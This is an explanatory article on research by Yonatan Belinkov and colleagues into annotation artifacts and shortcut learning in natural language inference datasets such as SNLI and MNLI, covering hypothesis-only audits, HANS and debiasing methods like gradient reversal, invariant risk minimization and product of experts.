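# Yonatan Belinkov's research on dataset artifacts and shortcut learning in natural language inference

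## What the task is, and how a model can answer without the premise

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, and neutral if it does neither. Researchers use the task to test how well a model handles the meaning of sentences. Yonatan Belinkov, a computer scientist who worked at Harvard and MIT in 2019 and at the Technion in Israel a year later, studied a flaw in many NLI datasets that lets a model find the right label from the hypothesis alone. Between 2019 and 2021, he and several co-authors designed and tested training methods meant to prevent this.

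If the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" is true, then "There are animals outdoors" is also true, so that hypothesis is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be true or false, so it is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction because the dogs cannot sit and run at once. All four sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote their dataset, as described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

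### How the artifacts got into the data

That dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photo descriptions. Bowman and colleagues showed the captions, without the photos, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. For each caption, a worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

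This design addressed the problems that earlier datasets were too small for training neural networks and that many of their pairs had no clear label. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same event, and tying both to the same photo largely removes that ambiguity. The design also keeps the three labels equally common, so a model that always gives the same answer is right only about a third of the time.

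In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed much the same procedure to build MNLI, also called MultiNLI. The premises in its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres of American English, including fiction, telephone calls and travel guides. The "matched" test examples come from the five genres in the training data, and the "mismatched" ones come from the other five.

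About 2,500 people worked on SNLI, writing well over two hundred hypotheses each on average, and they fell into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured which words appear with each label more often than chance would predict. An easy way to write a true sentence is to make the caption vaguer, so generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" point to entailment. For neutral sentences, workers added a detail that the caption leaves open, often a cause or a purpose, so "because" became a clue. For contradictions, many of them negated something with "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in the photo were sleeping. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is a clue too, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.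 Some of these habits may come from the instructions, whose sample entailment contains "animals" and "outdoors" and whose sample neutral sentence includes a purpose, "to catch a stick".

A pattern of this kind is an *artifact*. It comes from how people made the dataset, and it predicts the label without being part of the task. Belinkov's papers also call it a dataset bias, in the statistical rather than the social sense. The link between "nobody" and contradiction is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in SNLI but may not hold elsewhere. A model takes a *shortcut* when it relies on such a link instead of comparing the two sentences. An artifact doesn't make any single example wrong, and Gururangan and colleagues point out that the problem lies in the distribution of the examples.

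### The hypothesis-only audit

To check a dataset for such artifacts, a researcher deletes the premise from every training and test example and trains a classifier from scratch on the hypotheses and their labels. The researcher then compares this hypothesis-only model's test accuracy with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. If the labels depended on both sentences, the two accuracies should be about equal.

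In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this audit on ten datasets. They used InferSent, a common NLI model at the time, and removed the part that processes the premise. In the table, "written" means that people wrote the hypotheses for the dataset, "judged" means that people only labeled existing pairs, and "recast" means that a program converted data from another language task.

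| Dataset | Hypotheses | Majority class (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written | 34.28 | 69.00 |
| MNLI (matched, development data) | written | 35.45 | 55.52 |
| SciTail | judged | 60.04 | 66.56 |
| JOCI | judged | 57.26 | 62.61 |
| ADD-1 | judged | 85.27 | 85.27 |
| SICK | judged | 56.87 | 56.87 |
| MPE | judged | 42.40 | 42.40 |
| SPR | recast | 65.44 | 86.57 |
| FN+ | recast | 57.48 | 61.11 |
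| DPR | recast | 49.95 | 49.95 |

The hypothesis-only model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets, and its score on SNLI was double the baseline. On the other four, it defaulted to the majority label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues saw no general rule connecting how a dataset was built with the size of the gain.

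To see what the classifier had picked up, they looked for "give-away" words. For each word *w* and label *l* they computed the share of the word's occurrences that fall under that label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three balanced labels, a word unrelated to the label should appear with each one about a third of the time. In SNLI, 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" are in contradictions, as are all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". In MPE, where the audit found no leak, the most frequent word on the contradiction list is "sitting", at only 51%. The slides for the 2018 conference talk *Hypothesis Only Models in Natural Language Inference* show "A woman is sleeping" as the hypothesis for both a woman singing at a piano and a woman laughing at her baby shower. "Sleeping" is so often a contradiction because photo captions mostly describe activities, and nearly all of them are impossible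 while asleep.

A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can also use cues other than single words. In FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and the bad replacements left broken grammar, which the classifier could use as a sign of non-entailment. In SPR, the classifier could guess that "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false. A careful reader could make the same guess from knowledge of the world, so a high hypothesis-only score is not entirely due to artifacts.

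Adam Poliak, Jason Naradowsky, Aparajita Haldar, Rachel Rudinger and Benjamin Van Durme wrote this paper without Belinkov. Belinkov and Poliak had already written together in 2018 on using NLI to evaluate machine translation, but they published their work on artifacts in 2019.

Gururangan and colleagues carried out the same kind of audit at about the same time with a cruder text classifier, fastText, which largely ignores word order. It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI, 53.9% of matched MNLI and 52.3% of mismatched MNLI. In each test set, they called the examples fastText got right "easy" and grouped the rest into a *hard subset*, which Belinkov and others later used as a test. The best of the three full NLI models they retrained scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On matched MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

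Gururangan and colleagues concluded that researchers had overestimated their models. The gap supports this conclusion, but the full model still scored 72.7% on examples that fastText got wrong every time, so it was using something fastText lacked, most plausibly the premise. They also warned against repairing a dataset by keeping only its hard examples. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mainly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new artifact.

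### The same audit in 2025

SNLI is still in use, and models can still often predict its labels from the hypothesis alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained the language model ELECTRA-Small on SNLI and got 89.4% accuracy with the premise and 61.6% without it. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in examples labeled contradiction. ELECTRA-Small is tiny by current standards, so its scores are better evidence about the dataset than about today's models.

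Replacing the crowd workers with language models has not removed the problem either. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave slightly adapted SNLI instructions to three 2023 models, GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on the human-written data predicted the labels of GPT-4's examples better than those of SNLI, using patterns learned from the crowd workers' writing. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.82 on GPT-4's examples and 0.64 on SNLI, and one built on the language model BERT scored 0.88 and 0.72.

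The result is specific to GPT-4. On the Llama and Mistral data, the same BERT classifier scored 0.70 and 0.65, slightly below its SNLI result. Those two datasets still have strong artifacts of their own, since BERT classifiers trained and tested on a single model's output scored between 0.86 and 0.96. Much of this comes from repetition. In an earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), Proebsting and Poliak found "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Other words that give away the label, such as "There" and "couch", appear in the prompt's sample answers. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the instructions had influenced people in the same way.

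### What an audit can and cannot prove

A high hypothesis-only score proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given both sentences takes it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such models do in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. (Rudinger also co-wrote the 2018 audit.) The paper compares the audit to training a person on examples with the context removed. That person has to rely on artifacts, but might have learned the task properly from complete examples.

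They picked SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labeled correctly, and rewrote only the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise had a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the new one put her on its back in the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on ordinary SNLI, gave the new correct answer for about 73% of the 300 edited pairs, but for only 42% of those where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. The model therefore used the premise, though unevenly, and no one could have predicted how much from a hypothesis-only score.

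A low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with a modified version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis, chosen so that only the combination reveals the label. If the premise contains code word A, for example, the label is entailment when the hypothesis contains B, contradiction when it contains F and neutral when it contains D. Neither code word predicts the label alone, so hypothesis-only and premise-only baselines both miss the artifact, but a model that sees both sentences can score 100% without understanding either.

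Real data contain milder cases. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously failed. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", adding the word "camera" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct. In the training captions, children who face a camera tend to smile.

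### Word overlap and HANS

Word overlap is the best-known artifact that a hypothesis-only audit misses. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the label in MNLI is usually entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. A model can learn little even from the exceptions, because 133 of them have a negation only in the premise, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care", and the model can label those correctly with another shortcut based on negation.

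McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to find out whether models rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. It has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and every hypothesis reuses its premise's words. Half the pairs are entailments and half are not. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors." A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match gets the entailments right and the other pairs wrong, and the models of 2019 came close to this.

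Belinkov's papers start from these audits. He and Poliak contributed equally to two of the papers, *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) and *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2019), both written with Stuart Shieber, Benjamin Van Durme and Alexander Rush. The papers that followed have other first authors. Rabeeh Karimi Mahabadi wrote *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) with Belinkov and James Henderson; Victor Sanh wrote *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) with Thomas Wolf, Belinkov and Rush; and Michael Mendelson wrote *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) with Belinkov.

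## Training methods tested on planted shortcuts

An ordinary NLI model predicts the label from the premise and the hypothesis, so it can use an artifact in the hypothesis as a shortcut. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov and colleagues started from the reverse task, predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. The word "sleeping" in a hypothesis helps a model guess the label "contradiction", but when the label is already given, the word does little to identify the premise, which is the photo caption the crowdworker saw.

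Researchers often test such training methods first on planted shortcuts, which are artifacts they add to the data themselves. They then know exactly what the model should ignore and can remove or reverse the artifact in the test data.

### Why predicting the premise should help

Let P be the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the premise as

p(P | y, H) = p(y | P, H) × p(P | H) / p(y | H)

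or, in logarithms,

log p(P | y, H) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

Ordinary training maximizes only the term log p(y | P, H). The last term subtracts log p(y | H), the log probability of the label given the hypothesis alone. If a model ignores the premise, these two terms are equal and cancel. For example, if it has learned that hypotheses with "sleeping" are contradictions 88% of the time, ordinary training rewards this, but with the last term included the model gets log 0.88 − log 0.88 = 0, the same as for a blind guess among three labels. If it instead uses the premise to raise the probability of the right label from 1/3 to 0.9, it gains log 0.9 − log 1/3, or about 1.

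The remaining term is log p(P | H), which Belinkov and colleagues treat as a constant by assuming that premises and hypotheses are independent when the label is unknown. This is false for SNLI, where workers wrote every hypothesis about a particular caption. A hypothesis about a girl riding an ox makes a caption about an ox far more likely. The error is harmless if p(P | H) is a fixed property of the data, because training cannot change it and can leave it out. It matters more when a method also uses the independence assumption to estimate p(y | H), as one of the two methods below does.

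### Two ways to approximate it

Estimating the probability of a whole sentence is hard, so Belinkov and colleagues kept the ordinary classifier and only approximated the term −log p(y | H). In their model, an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicts the label from the two lists.

Method 1 adds a hypothesis-only classifier, which tries to predict the label from the encoded hypothesis. The two parts of the model then have opposing goals:

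- The encoders and the main classifier maximize log p(y | P, H) − α log p(y | H).
- The hypothesis-only classifier maximizes β log p(y | H).

The weight α sets how strongly training discourages the model from revealing the label through the hypothesis, and β sets how strongly the hypothesis-only classifier is trained to find it. *Gradient reversal* combines both goals in one training run. A gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to improve its predictions. Training passes it backwards from the classifier to the encoder, and gradient reversal flips its sign on the way. As a result, the hypothesis-only classifier gets better at finding the artifact, while the encoder changes to make the artifact harder to find.

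Method 2 replaces the premise in a fraction α of the training pairs with the premise of another, randomly chosen example and keeps the original label. A model can predict that label only from the hypothesis, so for these pairs Method 2 reverses the gradient into the hypothesis encoder and scales it by β. It doesn't update the premise encoder on them, because a random premise has no reliable relation to the label. The real and swapped pairs share one classifier, because a separate classifier for the swapped pairs might train badly and miss an artifact that is still in the encoding.

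Belinkov and colleagues justify Method 2 by writing p(y | H) as the average of p(y | P′, H) over possible premises P′. They draw these premises uniformly, which requires premises and hypotheses to be independent. They then replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, citing Jensen's inequality, and present the result as a lower bound on −log p(y | H). It is actually an upper bound. For the probabilities 1 and 0.25, the negative logarithm of the average is 0.47, and the average of the negative logarithms is 0.69. Increasing an upper bound need not increase the original objective, so this argument does not justify Method 2, though the method may still work as a heuristic.

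A random premise can also leave the original label correct. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo, so a caption from another photo will often contradict the hypothesis. If the original label was "contradiction", Method 2 may well be training the encoder against a correct answer.

### The letter experiment

To test both methods, Belinkov and colleagues built a miniature NLI task out of letters. The premise entails the hypothesis if both start with the same letter. They added a "c" to every entailed hypothesis in the training data but not in the test data.

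| Premise | Hypothesis in training | Hypothesis in testing | Entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ac | a | true |
| a | b | b | false |
| b | bc | b | true |
| b | a | a | false |

The ordinary model learned to answer "true" if an example contained a "c" and "false" otherwise. This rule is always right on the 1,000 training examples. The test examples contain no "c", so the model answered "false" every time and scored 50%.

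Both methods reached 100% accuracy on the test data with suitable settings. For Method 1, no run with β at 1 or below exceeded 50%, and every run with β at 3.5 or above reached 100%. Method 2 needed a larger β and failed when too many premises were random. The real NLI datasets needed weaker settings than the letter task. Belinkov and colleagues suggest this may be because the letter task is so clear-cut.

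The experiment is a fair test of gradient reversal but a poor test of the argument for predicting the premise, because each hypothesis in the four training rows occurs with only one premise. A model could predict every premise without looking at the label, by copying the hypothesis's first letter if there is a "c" and choosing the other letter if there isn't. Belinkov and colleagues are right that looking for "c" alone would not beat chance at this task, but a model trained to predict premises could still learn to combine it with the first letter. Methods 1 and 2 avoid this particular shortcut because they never predict a premise.

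### A model that does predict premises

In *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021), Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov trained the model that the 2019 paper had only approximated. They put a marker for the label in front of the hypothesis and trained BART, a pretrained language model that reads one text and writes another, to write the premise. To classify a new pair, they tried all three markers and chose the label whose marker made the actual premise most probable. A model that works this way is a *generative classifier*.

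Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a prediction:

p(y | P, H) = p(P | y, H) × p(y | H) / p(P | H)

Here p(y | H) is the prior, the model's belief about the label before it considers the premise. In an ordinary classifier, artifacts shape this belief. In a generative classifier, the researcher can simply set it, and Asael and colleagues made it uniform, at 1/3 for each label. They then proved that the hypothesis alone tells the model nothing about the label. Averaged over all possible premises, the probability of a label is

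Σ p(y | P, H) × p(P | H) = Σ p(P | y, H) × 1/3 = 1/3

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible premises add up to 1.

The average, however, uses the model's own distribution of premises, which can be very different from the real one. Suppose the hypothesis contains "sleeping". The model could make every real caption more probable under "contradiction" than under the other labels, and assign the remaining probability under those labels to sentences no one would write. The average would still be 1/3 for each label, but the model would predict "contradiction" for every real caption.

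To test a planted shortcut, Asael and colleagues put one of three tokens in front of each MNLI hypothesis. With probability p the token matched the correct label, and otherwise they picked it at random. They then tested the models on hard MNLI examples without the tokens. The ordinary model did worse as p increased, while the generative model did about the same at every p and outperformed the ordinary one when p was high.

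On real artifacts, the generative classifier was much less accurate than the ordinary one. The table gives the accuracy of the BART models in percent.

| Model | SNLI test | SNLI hard | MNLI test | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 90.78 | 81.04 | 85.67 | 78.84 |
| Generative, uniform prior | 70.80 | 73.16 | 64.22 | 64.11 |
| Generative, then fine-tuned on labels | 86.30 | 82.20 | 79.66 | 76.45 |

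Asael and colleagues call the generative model unbiased because it does about equally well on the full test set and the hard subset, and because its answers barely correlate with those of a hypothesis-only model. But random guessing would also meet both criteria. Avoiding the shortcut should help on the hard subset, yet the generative model was about 8 points behind there on SNLI and 15 on MNLI.

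Their explanation is that most of a premise is irrelevant to the label. In a version of SNLI where people highlighted the words that explain each label, they marked fewer than 21% of the premise words on average. A generative model has to predict every premise word, including details like the color of a shirt or what someone is sitting on, and its training gives no extra weight to the words that matter for the label. The premises BART generated were also poor and repetitive. For the hypothesis "the woman is young", it wrote about an elderly woman on a bench for "contradiction" and a woman in a red shirt on a bench for "neutral".

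They therefore added a stage of discriminative fine-tuning, in which they computed the label probabilities with Bayes' rule and trained the model to predict the correct label. The prior came from a frozen hypothesis-only model during this stage, and they returned to the uniform prior at test time. The frozen model already accounts for what the artifacts predict, so training pushes the rest of the model less toward learning them. Accuracy on hard SNLI rose to 82.2%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's, but on hard MNLI the fine-tuned model was still 2.4 points below it.

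The choice of prior made a large difference. When Asael and colleagues used the uniform prior for both fine-tuning and testing, accuracy on the SNLI validation data was 13.2 points lower on hard examples than overall, compared with 11.9 points for the ordinary classifier. The proof covers this model too, so a uniform prior doesn't guarantee an unbiased model on real data. With the frozen prior, the gap was 6.6 points with or without the premise-writing stage. Most of the benefit in that comparison therefore came from the frozen prior, though they found that training was less stable and test-set results were worse without the premise-writing stage.

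Asael and colleagues also applied the approach to word overlap. The generative model was given only the words that the two sentences share and had to fill in the rest. On examples where overlap is misleading, it scored 65.6%, compared with 79.7% for the ordinary classifier. Fine-tuning raised the generative model's score to 75.0%. Without fine-tuning, it scored between 50.7% and 57.7% on the three parts of HANS, where guessing gives 50%. Asael and colleagues suspect that its training data rarely contained so much overlap.

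Generative classifiers have done better in some other tasks. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared them with ordinary classifiers on four image datasets and on CivilComments, a text dataset for detecting toxic comments. The generative models were the most accurate on all five when the usual shortcuts failed. On CivilComments, accuracy in the worst-classified group of comments rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but overall accuracy again fell, from 90.6% to 79.8%. In a simulation, Li and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when the genuine feature predicted the label less reliably.

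### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and three co-authors proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. It divides the training data into subsets, called environments, and looks for features whose link to the label is the same in all of them. If 70% of the examples containing "nobody" are labeled contradiction in one environment and 90% in another, the link is unstable and the model should not rely on it.

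Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, tested the usual practical version. It minimizes the sum over environments e of

R_e(Φ) + λ × ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖², at w = 1

Here Φ is the model, R_e(Φ) is its average error in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's outputs, making it more or less confident. The second term, weighted by λ, is a penalty that is zero if no small change in confidence would reduce the error in that environment. A model that relies on "nobody" should be about 70% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single confidence level makes the penalty zero in both.

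Dranker and colleagues began with a variant of the letter task. They appended one letter to most entailed hypotheses and another to most of the rest, so that the added letter matched the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the real rule was right only 75% of the time and the shortcut predicted the labels better. In the test data, the labels were clean and the added letter was always the one associated with the wrong label. Ordinary training scored 0% and IRM scored 100%.

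They then planted tokens in SNLI and trained BERT on it. The tokens indicated the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The table gives BERT's accuracy (%) on three versions of the test set.

| Training | Token right 80% of the time | Token random | Token always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 85.16 | 79.16 |
| IRM | 92.32 | 87.22 | 83.50 |
| Ordinary, on data without tokens | 89.97 | 89.33 | 88.93 |

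When the token was always wrong, IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ordinary training had lost to it. The model trained the ordinary way also did far better than in the letter task. Dranker and colleagues point out that BERT can get about 90% of SNLI right without the tokens, which are right only 80% of the time, so training pushed it less toward depending on them.

The strength of a natural artifact isn't known in advance, so Dranker and colleagues had to estimate it. They trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and used its confident predictions to separate examples where the artifact points to the correct label from those where it points to a wrong one. They then mixed the two kinds in different proportions to create the environments. For word overlap in MNLI, they did the same with a small model given only overlap and similarity features. They had to know where to look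 for the shortcut before they could build the environments, even though IRM's appeal in theory is that no one has to specify it.

On SNLI examples with a misleading artifact, IRM scored 65.1% and ordinary training 62.6%, a gain barely larger than the standard deviation of IRM's results between runs (2.3 points). IRM scored 6 points lower than ordinary training on examples where the artifact helps and almost 2 points lower on those without a clear artifact. For word overlap, IRM raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 62.7 to 64.1, with a standard deviation of 3.9. This gain came from entailed pairs with little overlap. On pairs with high overlap and no entailment, the kind that makes up the difficult half of HANS, IRM did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also did worse on HANS itself, and no better on SNLI examples with rewritten premises.

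IRM's advantage depended on three properties of the training data:

- **How common the artifact is.** IRM improved as more of the examples contained it.
- **How strongly it predicts the label.** Both methods got worse as the artifact became stronger, but ordinary training got worse faster.
- **How much data there is.** With natural artifacts, ordinary training won on small datasets, and for word overlap IRM came out ahead only on the largest one.

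Some IRM runs on the smaller datasets also collapsed to near-chance accuracy. These failures are easy to notice because accuracy on the training data collapses too. In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), David Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, calls the evidence that it beats ordinary training "limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization and to how little a model can learn about stable features from labels alone.

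### From planted to natural shortcuts

Tests on planted shortcuts can show that a method works under known conditions, and failures are easy to interpret. They are a poor guide to how much the method will help elsewhere, partly because the researcher decides how reliable the shortcut is compared with the real signal. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on nine combinations of dataset and artificial shortcut, using a small, frozen language model with a trainable classifier on top. When they reversed the shortcut, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

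Their main experiments with planted words included 20% label noise to stop the real signal from dominating. In one tuning experiment on news articles, ordinary training scored 41.0% with this noise and IRM scored 80.2%. Removing the noise while keeping the same IRM penalty weight reversed the ranking, with ordinary training at 80.7% and IRM at 73.3%.

A planted token also has no meaning, so a model can ignore it without losing accuracy, whereas a model that ignored a word like "sleeping", whose meaning bears on the label, would get some pairs wrong. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that inserted tokens don't capture correlations that arise naturally in text, and they ran two tests with more realistic shortcuts. The first used the link between gender and profession in a collection of biographies, though they still set the strength of the link by resampling the biographies, and added 25%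 label noise. With the link reversed in the test data, IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. In the second test, they inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. IRM raised accuracy on the test reviews only from 73.9% to 74.5%. A heavier penalty made the model less sensitive to the names, but accuracy fell to 70.4%.

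## Tests on real datasets where the shortcut fails

To test a training method against natural artifacts, researchers need examples where the shortcut gives wrong answers. Some come from other NLI datasets, which have different artifacts. Others come from sets built or selected for the purpose, such as HANS and the hard subsets.

### From SNLI to twelve other test sets

Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent on SNLI, with and without their two gradient-reversal methods, and tested it on twelve other sets. Ten came from the other nine datasets in the 2018 audit, with MNLI counted twice, as matched and mismatched. The remaining two were the hard subset of SNLI and the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language tests.

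Method 1, which adds a hypothesis-only classifier, beat ordinary training on nine of the twelve datasets. Eight of these gains were below two points, and the ninth, on SPR, was 6.5 points. Its accuracy on SNLI itself fell by 1.1 points on average. Method 2, which swaps in random premises, beat ordinary training on only five datasets, but by much larger margins. Its accuracy on SNLI fell by 11.2 points on average.

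The table compares Method 2's five wins with the majority-class baselines from the audit by Poliak and colleagues. *GLUE* (2018) gives the share of entailments in the diagnostic set as 42%. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Method 1 | Method 2 | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64 | 27.44 | 56.75 | 56.87 |
| ADD-1 | 66.15 | 66.15 | 83.46 | 85.27 |
| SPR | 52.48 | 58.99 | 65.42 | 65.44 |
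| FN+ | 50.87 | 52.48 | 57.03 | 57.48 |
| GLUE diagnostic | 38.50 | 40.49 | 43.21 | 42 |

Method 2 always scores within two points of the majority-class baseline, and beats it only on GLUE. A model that gave the same answer to every example would have scored about as well, though this doesn't prove that the model did so. There is further evidence of constant answers for ADD-1, because the model chosen for that dataset scored only 34.6% on SNLI, where a constant answer scores 34.3%.

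Belinkov and colleagues also tried 36 combinations of settings for each method and, for each target dataset, picked the one that did best on its development data (for GLUE, on MNLI's). The ordinary model had no such settings to tune, so some of Method 1's small gains may come from this selection. Choosing settings this way also means the method needs labeled examples from the new dataset.

On the hard subset of SNLI, where a method against hypothesis artifacts should help most, Method 1 lost 1.8 points and Method 2 lost 12.4. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the subset may still contain artifacts. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson attribute these losses to removing features from the encoding that give away the label but can also carry information the model needs. The results with stronger settings for Method 1 fit this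 explanation, because its gain on SICK rose to 11 points while its loss on the hard subset grew to 4.2.

The same three researchers later corrected several errors in the InferSent code and data processing and repeated the comparison on almost the same sets. Ordinary training scored 54.1% on SICK, up from 25.6%, and both methods did worse than ordinary training on eight of twelve sets. The network was smaller this time, so this is not an exact replication. The published scores for the two methods are also identical on every dataset, which may be a misprint. Still, most of the 31-point gain on SICK probably came from an unusually poor baseline.

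### Product of experts

Another approach changes how much the model learns from each example, without changing the encoder. In 2019, He He, Sheng Zha and Haohan Wang, and separately Christopher Clark, Mark Yatskar and Luke Zettlemoyer, applied *product of experts*, Geoffrey Hinton's technique for combining models, to dataset artifacts.

They first train a limited model that can use only the artifact, such as a hypothesis-only model. For each training example, they then add the limited model's logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, to the main model's logits. This is the same as multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. They compare this combined prediction with the correct label but update only the main model, which they later use alone.

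With two labels, each model needs only one logit, m for the main model and w for the limited one. If the correct label is the positive one, training pushes m up with a strength of

1 − sigmoid(m + w), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the main model is undecided, so m = 0:

| Limited model | w | Push on the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 4 | 0.018 |
| Unsure | 0 | 0.5 |
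| Confidently wrong | −4 | 0.982 |

Ordinary training would push with a strength of 0.5 in all three cases. With product of experts, the main model learns almost nothing from a contradiction that can be predicted from the word "nobody" alone, and a lot from an example where "nobody" suggests the wrong label.

The method is closely related to predicting the premise. If training succeeds perfectly, the combined prediction equals p(y | P, H). If the limited model has also learned p(y | H) exactly, the main model's own prediction is proportional to p(y | P, H) / p(y | H). By Bayes' rule, this ratio ranks the labels in the same order as p(P | y, H), which Belinkov and colleagues had set out to maximize.

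Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models at the same time, without letting the limited model's errors change any encoder the two share. They also proposed *debiased focal loss*, which reduces the weight of easy examples directly. If p_b and p_m are the probabilities that the limited and main models give to the correct label, the loss for one example is

−(1 − p_b)^γ × log p_m

They set γ to 2. An example then has a weight of 0.01 if the limited model gives the correct label 90% probability, and 0.44 if it gives all three labels equal probability.

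The table shows their results with BERT, in percent. The limited model received only the hypothesis for SNLI, and measures of word overlap and similarity between the two sentences for MNLI and HANS.

| Training | SNLI test | SNLI hard | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.53 | 80.53 | 84.51 | 61.88 |
| Product of experts | 90.11 | 82.15 | 84.19 | 66.31 |
| Debiased focal loss | 89.57 | 83.01 | 83.95 | 69.26 |

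BERT lost less than a point on the ordinary test sets. With debiased focal loss, the older InferSent model lost 10.7 points on the full SNLI test set, though it gained 4.1 on the hard subset. About a third of the test set is hard, so the model's accuracy on the easy examples must have fallen by about 18 points.

The methods corrected only the artifact that the limited model captured. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model on MNLI, HANS scores did not improve (60.4% and 60.6%, against 61.9% for ordinary training). Using both limited models together raised HANS accuracy to 68.0% and 69.1%, and hard MNLI accuracy by about a point. They also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on twelve other sets. On the ten sets other than MNLI, both methods beat ordinary training by 0.2 to 3.8 points, again with settings chosen for each target.

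### A weak learner instead of a hand-built model

Building the limited model by hand requires someone to find the artifact first. Sanh and colleagues instead used a *weak learner*, a model too small to learn the task well. They expected it to pick up shortcuts first because these are easier to learn. Their weak learner, TinyBERT, has 4 million parameters, while the main model, BERT-base, has 110 million. They trained TinyBERT in the ordinary way on the same complete examples as BERT-base, froze it, and combined the two in a product of experts.

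To check what the weak learner had learned, Sanh and colleagues categorized 1,000 MNLI training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It predicted contradiction for 46% of them and entailment for 51%. In 43% of the 1,000, it predicted contradiction and the hypothesis contained a negation. In another 43%, it predicted entailment and the premise and hypothesis shared at least five words. In one negation case, it labeled "Jon didn't say anything" a contradiction although the premise described Jon standing in silence. These patterns match the two best-known MNLI artifacts, which the weak learner picked up although the researchers had not specified them. They also noticed that it associated words such as "dull" and "boring" with contradiction.

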